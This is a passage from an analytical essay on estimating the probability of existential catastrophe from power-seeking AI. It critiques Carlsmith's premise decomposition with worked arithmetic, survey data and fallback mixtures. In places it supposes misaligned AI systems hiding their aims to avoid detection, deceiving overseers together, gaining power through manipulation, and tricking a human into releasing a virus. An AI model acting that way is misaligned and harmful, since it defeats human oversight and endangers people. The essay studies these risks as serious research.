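Carlsmith's premises lead the reader to ask how likely a particular system is to take over. Lifland thought the better question was how likely the world is to reach a stable state in which nobody deploys such a system. The difference matters when there are many developers. If ten companies each have a 10% chance of deploying a dangerous system and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 65%. Premise 4 refers to "some" systems, so it covers all ten, but a reader who pictures one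 careful company will give an answer closer to 10%. Lifland also thought that very high probabilities may be right for some premises, and that people hesitate to give them because doing so feels overconfident.

Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed how much depends on reaching a state in which no actor deploys such systems. He resisted assessing good outcomes in general, because that would bring in misuse, disasters unrelated to AI, and mediocre futures. Lifland replied that even someone concerned only with obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them. It takes little effort to estimate both the probability that things go wrong and the probability that we reach a stable state. If those estimates are 5% and 60%, the remaining 35% is either a third kind of outcome or a mistake.

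### Concepts that may not fit

Other flaws would make the estimate too high. Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable planner with almost any goal has a reason to gain power because power would help achieve it. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this idea, and that none of the idea's leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Thorstad, a philosopher, was also one of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. He gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, and his overall estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million.

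A weak defence of a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. If Thorstad is right, a reader who relied on the defences he criticises should lower their probabilities for premises 3 and 4 towards what they would have believed without those defences. An estimate as low as one in five million requires positive reasons to think that AI systems won't seek power or won't succeed. One reviewer, Ben Levinstein, gave such a reason when he pointed out that humans, the only advanced planners we know, aren't especially power-seeking.

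Carlsmith gave some weight to the possibility that it is misguided to think of AI systems as rational agents. In his replies to Soares, he described systems that plan in a brittle, narrow way and never respond to opportunities for power. He compared them to a squirrel, which stores nuts for the winter but does nothing else that would help it survive. Soares thought such systems would be of little use. He argued that any AI that can design a complicated machine that works in the real world has to focus on what its choices will lead to, which he would call planning in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether this kind of planning makes an agent seek power, since a program can carry out clever plans in a computer game without doing anything strategic elsewhere.

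Nobody has settled this, and it is the strongest candidate for a flaw that lowers the estimate, because it would affect several premises at once. But p already includes part of this doubt. Carlsmith's 20% chance that premise 2 is false comes mainly from the possibility that useful AI doesn't need planning and an understanding of power. He also wrote that he had tried, in a hazy way, to allow for two broader doubts: that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he talked to about AI were already worried about it. A critic who lowers the premises' probabilities and then raises e for the same reasons counts those reasons twice.

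### People who fight back

A decomposition could also overstate the risk by ignoring how people would respond to failures. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* avoids this by considering responses such as product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even bans. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries like the US, and societies have held back from human cloning. Carlsmith gave premise 5 only 40% because the world might respond in these ways. He also described how the responses could fail. AI capabilities might grow too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes. Safe systems might cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. Misaligned agents might also behave well for years after deployment, because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk of detection.

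Several reviewers thought Carlsmith should have put more trust in human efforts to correct AI failures. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected correction to be relatively easy unless AI capabilities explode or systems deceive us together for a long time, and he put premise 5 at 20%. An anonymous software engineer expected early warnings to prevent the worst failures, and so put premise 4 at 10%.

Soares drew the opposite lesson from the coronavirus, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. He predicted that the world would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but offered the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as counterexamples. He also thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, the result could be research bans and countries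 threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he expected it never to happen, because few systems could do that much damage without being able to kill everyone. This point led Carlsmith to consider raising his probability for premise 5. At 60% instead of 40%, his product would be 7.7%.

Both men are arguing about what probability to assign to a premise, and their disagreement doesn't affect the decomposition's structure. The structural question is whether an earlier step makes a later one more or less likely, and countermeasures can reverse the direction. In the Trump example, passing each stage makes the candidate more likely to pass the next. A trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI raises the probability of premise 5 in one way, since it shows that the systems are dangerous and that earlier precautions failed, but it also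 lowers it, because frightened governments act. A reader who doesn't update premise 5 on premise 4 has made a mistake, but the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

### Chains for survival

The multiple-stage fallacy can also push a risk estimate up, if a pessimist lists what must go right instead of what must go wrong. In Soares's example, humanity survives until 2070 only if we have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and the research community takes safety seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares didn't endorse the numbers, but used them to show that modest-looking doubts can produce a high risk as easily as a low one.

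Carlsmith answered that we don't need all three. We might survive with less time, or a not very competent community might solve a fairly easy problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold and has an even chance when at least one doesn't, the probability of survival is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 61%

The pessimist's chain has left out the same term as the optimist's.

Harms gives an example with a different flaw. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity must survive 2026, then 2027, and so on. If the chance of surviving each year is 99%, the chance of dying at some point in the century is 63%. The mistake is to give 2093 the same risk as 2026. If superintelligence has existed for decades without killing anyone, we have probably found a way to live with it, so the estimated risk should fall. Even a small failure to update each year compounds over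 100 years. Suppose the world is equally likely to be safe, with no risk in any year, or dangerous, with a 2% risk each year. The risk in the first year is 1%, as in Harms's example, but the risk over the century is about 43%, half of the 87% risk in the dangerous world. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the risk for the next year is down to about 0.5%.

Soares recommends writing down both chains, one for catastrophe and one for survival, and reconciling them. Carlsmith's positive version only restates his premises as ways we might be fine, any one of which is enough. Its 95% is therefore 100% minus his original 5%, as Soares pointed out. A separate survival chain would have different steps, so its probability and the first chain's might not add up to 100%.

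### Does uncertainty about each step lower the risk?

Froolow's essay *Dissolving AI Risk* argues that a decomposition overstates the risk if it ignores how uncertain each step is. Someone who writes 50% for a step may think the probability could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and most combinations of such values multiply to a small number.

If a decomposition has four steps, each with a best guess of 50%, their product is 6.25%. If the right figure for each step is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, independently of the others, the average for each step is still 50%.

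| Steps at 80% | Share of cases | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 16 | 0.16% |
| One | 4 in 16 | 0.64% |
| Two | 6 in 16 | 2.56% |
| Three | 4 in 16 | 10.24% |
| All four | 1 in 16 | 40.96% |

The median, the middle value, is 2.56%, less than half of the original figure. In 11 of the 16 cases the risk is below 6.25%. But the average over all 16 is

(0.16 + 4 × 0.64 + 6 × 2.56 + 4 × 10.24 + 40.96)/16 = 6.25%

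exactly what it was before. This holds for any independent uncertainties, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. Uncertainty about the steps spreads the possible risks out without changing their average.

The average is the one to act on, because it gives the probability of X. In 1,600 worlds like this one, with every combination in its proper proportion, we should expect 100 catastrophes, whereas using the median would give 41. The mixed estimate m is an arithmetic average for the same reason. The median shows whether the risk is probably high or probably low. That can be useful to know, because if most of the risk comes from a few combinations, research that shows whether we are in one of them is very valuable.

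Uncertainty about the steps' probabilities raises the average risk if the estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose there is an equal chance that all four steps have a probability of 20% or that all four have a probability of 80%. The average risk is then half of 0.16% plus half of 40.96%, or 20.6%, more than three times the original figure. The reviewers' answers suggest that uncertainty about AI is partly correlated in this way. Carlsmith sampled values for his premises from ranges, which slightly narrowed the spread of 1% to 40%, but he warned that this method failed to capture some of the correlations.

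The calculation assumes that a probability can have an unknown right value. Carlsmith disliked that idea and preferred to ask what probability he would settle on if he thought for longer. The arithmetic is the same either way, because someone who expects to end up at 20% or 80%, with equal probability, after more thought should now say 50%.

### New evidence and structural flaws

A decomposition can become outdated without being flawed. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that parts of alignment are proving easier than researchers feared. It also quotes Jan Leike, who says the work is still in "easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. This evidence bears on premise 3. If a reader lowers that premise from 40% to 30%, Carlsmith's product falls from 5.1% to 3.9%. If the reader has also become certain that advanced agents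 will be possible by 2070, premise 1 rises to 100% and the product to 5.9%. Both changes affect the model estimate p, but neither is a reason to change e.

A reader can tell a wrong probability from a flawed list of premises by asking which one a discovery would change. Finding out that testing catches most dangerous systems would change a probability. If systems with no grasp of power turned out to seek it anyway, the list itself would have to change, because a step Carlsmith treated as necessary wouldn't be. Some discoveries do both. If a company deployed an unsafe system that nobody had wanted to deploy, a reader might raise the probability of premise 4 and also add a route that skips premise 3.

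Confusing doubt about a premise with doubt about the model's structure leads to double counting. Suppose someone reads that alignment is proving easier, lowers premise 3, and then also raises the chance that the model is flawed because "the pessimists were wrong about alignment". If the fallback is lower than the model's estimate, the same news has lowered the overall estimate twice. The opposite mistake is to adjust the premises to make up for a flaw in the model. A reader who learns of a route to catastrophe that skips a step can raise the other premises until the product looks right, but later evidence about one of those premises will then move the estimate by the wrong amount.

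## Which fallback to use for AI catastrophe, with worked mixtures

A reader who doubts Carlsmith's decomposition needs a fallback estimate for his X, an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. There are no past cases to base one on, so the candidates are analogies, the record of earlier predictions, surveys of researchers and forecasters, and shorter arguments. The candidates that include numbers range from about 1% to nearly 20%. Most of them answer a slightly different question from Carlsmith's, and some depend on the same ideas as his premises.

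### A program that mixes two views

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project has come closest to doing the whole calculation. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate on AI catastrophe and the links between them. In 2023 members of the project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program. The user sets a probability for each of the six premises with a slider, and the program multiplies the probabilities. The user can also bring in the estimates of Open Philanthropy's reviewers and weight some reviewers more heavily than others.

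Next, the user estimates the risk from the outside view as a probability from 0 to 1, judging by how similar cases have turned out instead of by the steps of the argument. The program fixes the weight of the outside view at 1 and lets the user choose the weight of Carlsmith's chain. The project's guide uses 3 as an example. If the chain gives 5% and the outside view 20%, the weighted average is 8.75% at 3 to 1 and 12.5% at 1 to 1. Researchers at a workshop on the program thought the default setting gave the outside view too little weight and suggested 1 to 1.

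These weights only reflect how much the user wants each kind of reasoning to count. They are not 1 − e and e, so 3 to 1 does not mean a 25% chance that the chain is flawed. A user might give the outside view equal weight because she thinks both kinds contain evidence, without believing that Carlsmith's chain has a 50% chance of being flawed.

The outside-view number isn't f either, because the program doesn't ask the user to assume that the chain is flawed. Suppose her chain gives 5%, she thinks it has a 25% chance of being flawed, and her outside view is 10%. Using the 10% as f gives 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10%, or 6.25%. But if the 10% was her probability of catastrophe with everything considered, it is m, and the formula implies an f of 25%.

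### Five kinds of similar case

The project lists five reference classes in which commentators have placed the argument for AI catastrophe, but the program has no base rate for any of them. The user reads about them and then enters her own numbers for two broad outside views.

| Reference class | Similar cases | Effect on a low estimate such as 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Second species | More intelligent species displacing others | Raises it |
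| Past doom arguments | Earlier predictions of human extinction | Lowers it |
| Most important century | Claims that one period decides the future | Lowers it, unless other evidence marks out this century |
| Futurism | Long-range forecasts that nobody could check along the way | Raises e, with no clear direction for f |
| Transformative technology | Predictions that an invention will remake society | Lowers it |

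If we should reason as though we were chosen at random from everyone who will ever live, it would be surprising to live in the most important century, the one that settles humanity's future. Karnofsky answers that economic growth is close to the fastest in history and can't continue at this pace for more than a few thousand years. That is evidence, independent of any argument about AI, that we live at an unusual time.

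For the futurism reference class, the project suggests comparing forecasts about AI with the record of professional futurists. A bad record would be a good reason to distrust Carlsmith's chain, but it couldn't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the chain is wrong. The reference class for transformative technology suggests a lower estimate, because forecasters have often overestimated how much a new technology would change society.

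The second-species analogy is the only one of the five that clearly raises a low estimate. Humans became the dominant species through intelligence and drove many other species extinct, and a more intelligent AI might do the same to us. The idea goes back to Alan Turing in the 1950s, so critics have had far longer to attack it than to attack Carlsmith's premises. It doesn't give an obvious probability, because nobody can say how many comparable encounters there have been.

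The analogy also shares an assumption with Carlsmith's chain, that a highly capable AI would pursue goals of its own, as an animal does. If AI systems turn out not to be agents of that kind, both fail. The analogy is unaffected if the chain fails because Carlsmith missed a route to catastrophe, or because his steps are more closely linked than he thought. It can therefore support a high f for these last two flaws, but not for the first.

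### The record of failed predictions

Past predictions of doom at least allow a rough calculation. As an invented example, suppose 50 people have carefully argued that humanity would end, and all were wrong. Statisticians sometimes estimate a rate by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so we add one correct prediction and one wrong one. That gives one in 52, or 1.9%. This fallback's main advantage is that it hardly depends on Carlsmith's reasoning.

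The record of failed extinction predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. Tegmark and Bostrom made this argument about planets. The list of smaller disasters is more informative, because people would survive to record a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity.

Some of the failed predictions may also have been successful warnings. The MTAIR project describes a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. If someone predicts a disaster unless people act, and people do act, the prediction wasn't wrong. Such efforts are still a reason to expect fewer catastrophes, but Carlsmith already considered them in his premises on damage and loss of power.

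If an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, it implies that the catastrophe probably won't happen. Even if 20 separate arguments each gave 5% and were all correct, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the catastrophes happened.

The record covers good and bad arguments together, so 1.9% is closer to a direct estimate of m than of f. Someone who accepts it as m can't also give Carlsmith's chain a 60% chance of being sound, because the sound case alone would contribute 0.6 × 5%, or 3%. To get 1.9%, they would have to put e above about 62%.

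### What forecasters and researchers answered

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a forecasting tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the tournament brought together experts on the various risks and superforecasters, people with an accurate record on short-range questions. FRI now surveys a standing panel on AI, called LEAP. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The 2026 medians appear in insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on a Bloomberg article.

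| Panel | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts on the risks, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The 2022 question was about the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the wording is close but not identical. Because the expert panels had different kinds of people on them, the drop from 12% to 5% doesn't mean that anyone became less worried. The superforecasters' figure for 2030 rose tenfold, while their figure for 2100 hardly moved.

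Carlsmith's date, 2070, falls between FRI's dates of 2050 and 2100. Interpolating linearly between the 2026 answers for those years gives about 1.5% for superforecasters and 3.2% for AI experts. Both groups roughly doubled their figures when asked to assume rapid progress in AI, so a reader who expects such progress would start from about 3% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. She also has reason to check for newer answers, because FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that both groups had within nine months raised their expectations of AI's impact.

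FRI and Carlsmith define catastrophe differently. If AI systems permanently took power without killing many people, that would count under Carlsmith's definition but not FRI's. An engineered virus or a nuclear war that AI helped to escalate, both of which participants mentioned, could count under FRI's definition even if no AI system had sought power.

AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys AI researchers, asks a question closer to Carlsmith's. In 2023 it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without giving a date. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 researchers. A later survey, from December 2024 but published only in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers,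 according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the later survey responded. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, 10% is too high for the profession as a whole. The average depends heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average answer of about 50% to a similar question before the event began.

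The wording of a question also matters. FRI had to revise its report *Introducing LEAP* after an error over a question that asked people to predict what others would conclude, which is different from asking for their own probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That result can't be used as a probability of catastrophe either, because someone could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

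Some groups' answers are more independent of the decomposition than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Their answers can't rely much on Carlsmith's premises, so they are more independent, but they may not be based on much else either. The superforecasters of 2022 had discussed the arguments with the risk experts and agreed with them on many quantitative predictions about AI. They still gave a much lower risk, apparently because they distrusted this kind of argument in general. Their figure therefore already includes a judgement about whether such a chain of premises is sound.

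### Distrust of long abstract arguments

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended that general distrust in a 2023 essay. He was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, partly because they depend on long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. He was also concerned about selection, since readers see only the arguments that somebody bothered to find and pass on, and he thought the communities that do this have faults in how they form beliefs. He still considered the risk important but rejected treating catastrophe as almost certain.

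These are reasons to raise e. With a 50% chance of a flaw and a fallback of 5%, an estimate of 80% falls to 42.5%, but an estimate of 5% does not change. Sempere's argument is therefore a good reply to someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, but by itself it does not justify going below Carlsmith's figure.

Some evidence supports the selection he describes. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of large AI companies. According to SMARTmania, one of them put the chance of extinction at about half and another at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety staff are over-represented. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety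 researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. A reader who collects figures like these from the news will get a higher average than one who surveys the whole field.

Selection can also favor reassuring arguments. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down the potential power of what they are building. Companies have commercial reasons to circulate reassuring arguments, and people outside the field may stop listening before they have heard the best case for concern. Unless a reader can tell which selection effect is stronger, selection is a reason for more doubt but not for a lower fallback.

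Defenders of high estimates can also reply that reassuring arguments are just as abstract. The belief that governments will react in time, or that training will make systems safe, also rests on a chain of untested claims about machines that don't exist yet. Someone who distrusts all such chains has no reason to treat "no catastrophe" as the default.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Critics say the forecasts of extinction lack the detail needed to test them. The researcher Thomas Larsen responded by describing how a superintelligent system could trick a human into making and releasing a deadly virus. Soares suggested that an AI could make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with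 a doctorate in microbiology, replied that building such an organism requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and would probably fail.

Xing's point lowers the probability of one route to catastrophe. It would lower the total much more if there were no other routes, so the exchange matters most to someone whose f depends on engineered viruses. Khlaaf's point bears on e, because errors in a claim that nobody can test go uncorrected. It gives no reason to think the catastrophe is improbable.

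### A shorter chain

A simpler model is the natural fallback for a reader who thinks six steps are too many. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out, and then criticises, a version with three claims: superhuman AI systems are likely to pursue goals, those goals are likely to be bad for humans, and if most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

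The MTAIR project proposed shortening Carlsmith's own chain in a similar way. The proposal combines his first two premises into a single question about whether people will build advanced agents, keeps the premise on safety, and combines the last three into the chance of a takeover if the agents are misaligned. With his numbers, the three steps are 52%, 40% and 24.7%, and the product is still 5.1%.

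Merging the steps changes the answer only if the reader makes a new estimate for the merged step. People at the MTAIR workshop thought a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward stage to include, because an AI system might gain power legally, or through manipulation and economic pressure, without causing much visible damage first. A reader who pictures such cases might give the merged last step 50% instead of 24.7%, which would make the product 10.4%.

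That is a reasonable fallback if the flaw is in how Carlsmith divided the argument. But both short chains still assume there are systems that pursue goals in a way that threatens humans. If that assumption is wrong, neither chain works as a fallback.

### One fallback for every flaw

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader takes Carlsmith's 5% as p and gives the decomposition a 60% chance of being sound. The remaining 40% is a judgement, not based on any error rate, but it is plausible for a chain of untested claims about future machines. The simplest procedure is to use one candidate fallback for the entire 40%.

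| Fallback | f | m |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2026, adjusted to 2070 | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Fifty failed predictions (invented) | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| AI experts in 2026, adjusted to 2070 | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| AI researchers in 2024, median | 10% | 7.0% |
| Three-step chain with 50% for takeover | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| AI researchers in 2024, mean | 18% | 10.2% |

The fallbacks differ by a factor of twelve, but the mixed estimates differ by a factor of only about three, because the sound case contributes 3 percentage points in every row. None of the candidates fits the formula exactly, since none is an estimate of Carlsmith's X given that his chain is flawed. Using any of them for the entire 40% also ignores the kind of flaw, which determines whether the estimate should go up or down.

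### Three illustrative mixtures

A better mixture divides the 40% among particular flaws and gives each its own fallback. The next table covers missing routes to catastrophe, underrated links between Carlsmith's steps, and concepts that don't fit real AI systems. Two flaws can occur together, so the reader has to assign each such case to one row, for example the row of the flaw that matters more. All the numbers except Carlsmith's 5% are invented.

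| | f | Mostly structural flaws | Mostly conceptual flaws | Only conceptual flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | (p = 5%) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Missing routes | 15% | 15% | 5% | 0 |
| Underrated dependence | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Ill-fitting concepts | 1% | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Mixed estimate m | | 7.4% | about 5.1% | 3.4% |

For the first mixture, the sum is

m = 0.6 × 5% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% + 0.15 × 1% = 3% + 2.25% + 2% + 0.15% = 7.4%

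Defending 7.4% requires believing that the decomposition is more likely to be incomplete or badly linked than to use the wrong concepts, and that these faults add a lot of risk. An f of 15% means that if Carlsmith has missed a route, the true risk is three times what he calculated, whereas he thought the missing routes added only a percentage point or two. If f for that row were 7%, the total would be 6.2%.

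The 20% for underrated dependence is also on the high side. Averaging the products from Open Philanthropy's reviewers, instead of multiplying their average probabilities for each premise, raised the answer from 7.6% to 17%, a factor of about 2.2. Applying that factor to Carlsmith's figure gives about 11%. With fallbacks of 7% and 11% in place of 15% and 20%, the first mixture comes to 5.3%, close to Carlsmith's original figure. So anyone defending 7.4% has to argue for the two higher fallbacks, not just point out that the flaws are possible.

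The middle mixture is close to 5% because the low fallback for ill-fitting concepts offsets the high fallbacks for the other two flaws. A reader who defends it must believe that the concepts are three times as likely to be at fault as the other two flaws combined. Her final number is nearly the same as Carlsmith's, but she is no more confident in the decomposition than the other two readers are. If research showed that the concepts do fit, she would remove the 30% weight on that flaw, divide the remaining 4.75 points by 0.7, and get 6.8%. Evidence that they don't fit would move her towards 1%.

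Defending 3.4% requires the strongest claims. The defender must believe that Carlsmith has missed no important route and has linked the steps correctly, while still giving the concepts a 40% chance of being wrong. He must also defend an f of 1%. That may be reasonable if X is a takeover by power-seeking systems, which is much less likely if the concepts fit badly. It would be harder to defend if X included misuse or accidents, since these don't depend on AI systems having goals. Even an f of zero would only lower m to 3%, so he can't get much below 3.4% without changing the premises' probabilities or the 60% weight on the model.

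### Counting the same doubt twice

All three mixtures assume that Carlsmith's 5% doesn't include the doubts behind the 40%. But his 80% for the premise about incentives already reflects much of the doubt about ill-fitting concepts.

Suppose he would have given this premise 95% if he had been sure the concepts fit, and saw a 16% chance that they don't (both figures are invented). Multiplying 0.95 by 0.84 gives about 0.80, his actual figure. A reader who shares this doubt can leave it in the premise, or raise the premise to 95% and put the 16% in e with a fallback of 1%.

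| Where the doubt counts | p | e | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the premise only | 5.1% | 0 | 5.1% |
| In e only | 6.1% | 16% | 5.3% |
| In both | 5.1% | 16% | 4.5% |

The first two answers differ slightly because leaving the doubt in the premise treats the catastrophe as impossible if the concepts don't fit, while the fallback allows 1%. The third answer is too low because it counts the same doubt twice. The third mixture's 3.4% also does this if any of its 40% weight on the fallback reflects doubt that Carlsmith already counted. If all but 5 percentage points of his doubt about that premise is about whether the concepts fit, p should be 6.1% and the third mixture should give 4.1%.

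The same thing can happen with a panel. A superforecaster might put the risk at 5% if Carlsmith's chain is sound and 0.5% if it isn't, and give it a 40% chance of being sound. His survey answer would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5%, or 2.3%. A reader who sees the 2.3% might remember that long abstract arguments often fail and apply the same 60% doubt and 0.5% fallback again. She would get 1.2%, about half of what the forecaster believes, although she has no information that he lacked.

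Using a panel's answer as f causes the opposite error. With his 2.3% as her fallback and the same 60% doubt, she gets 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 2.3%, or 3.4%. This is higher than his estimate because his 2.3% already includes the case in which the chain is sound, and she has counted that case twice. If she trusts him on every input, she should use 2.3% as m.

To get a usable f from a panel, the organisers have to ask for it directly. FRI and AI Impacts asked for the overall chance of a catastrophe, not its chance if a particular argument fails. A better question would describe one flaw, for example that useful AI systems turn out not to plan ahead, and ask for the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 in that case. The organisers would also have to ask panellists to assume the flaw is real, since e already covers the chance that it isn't.
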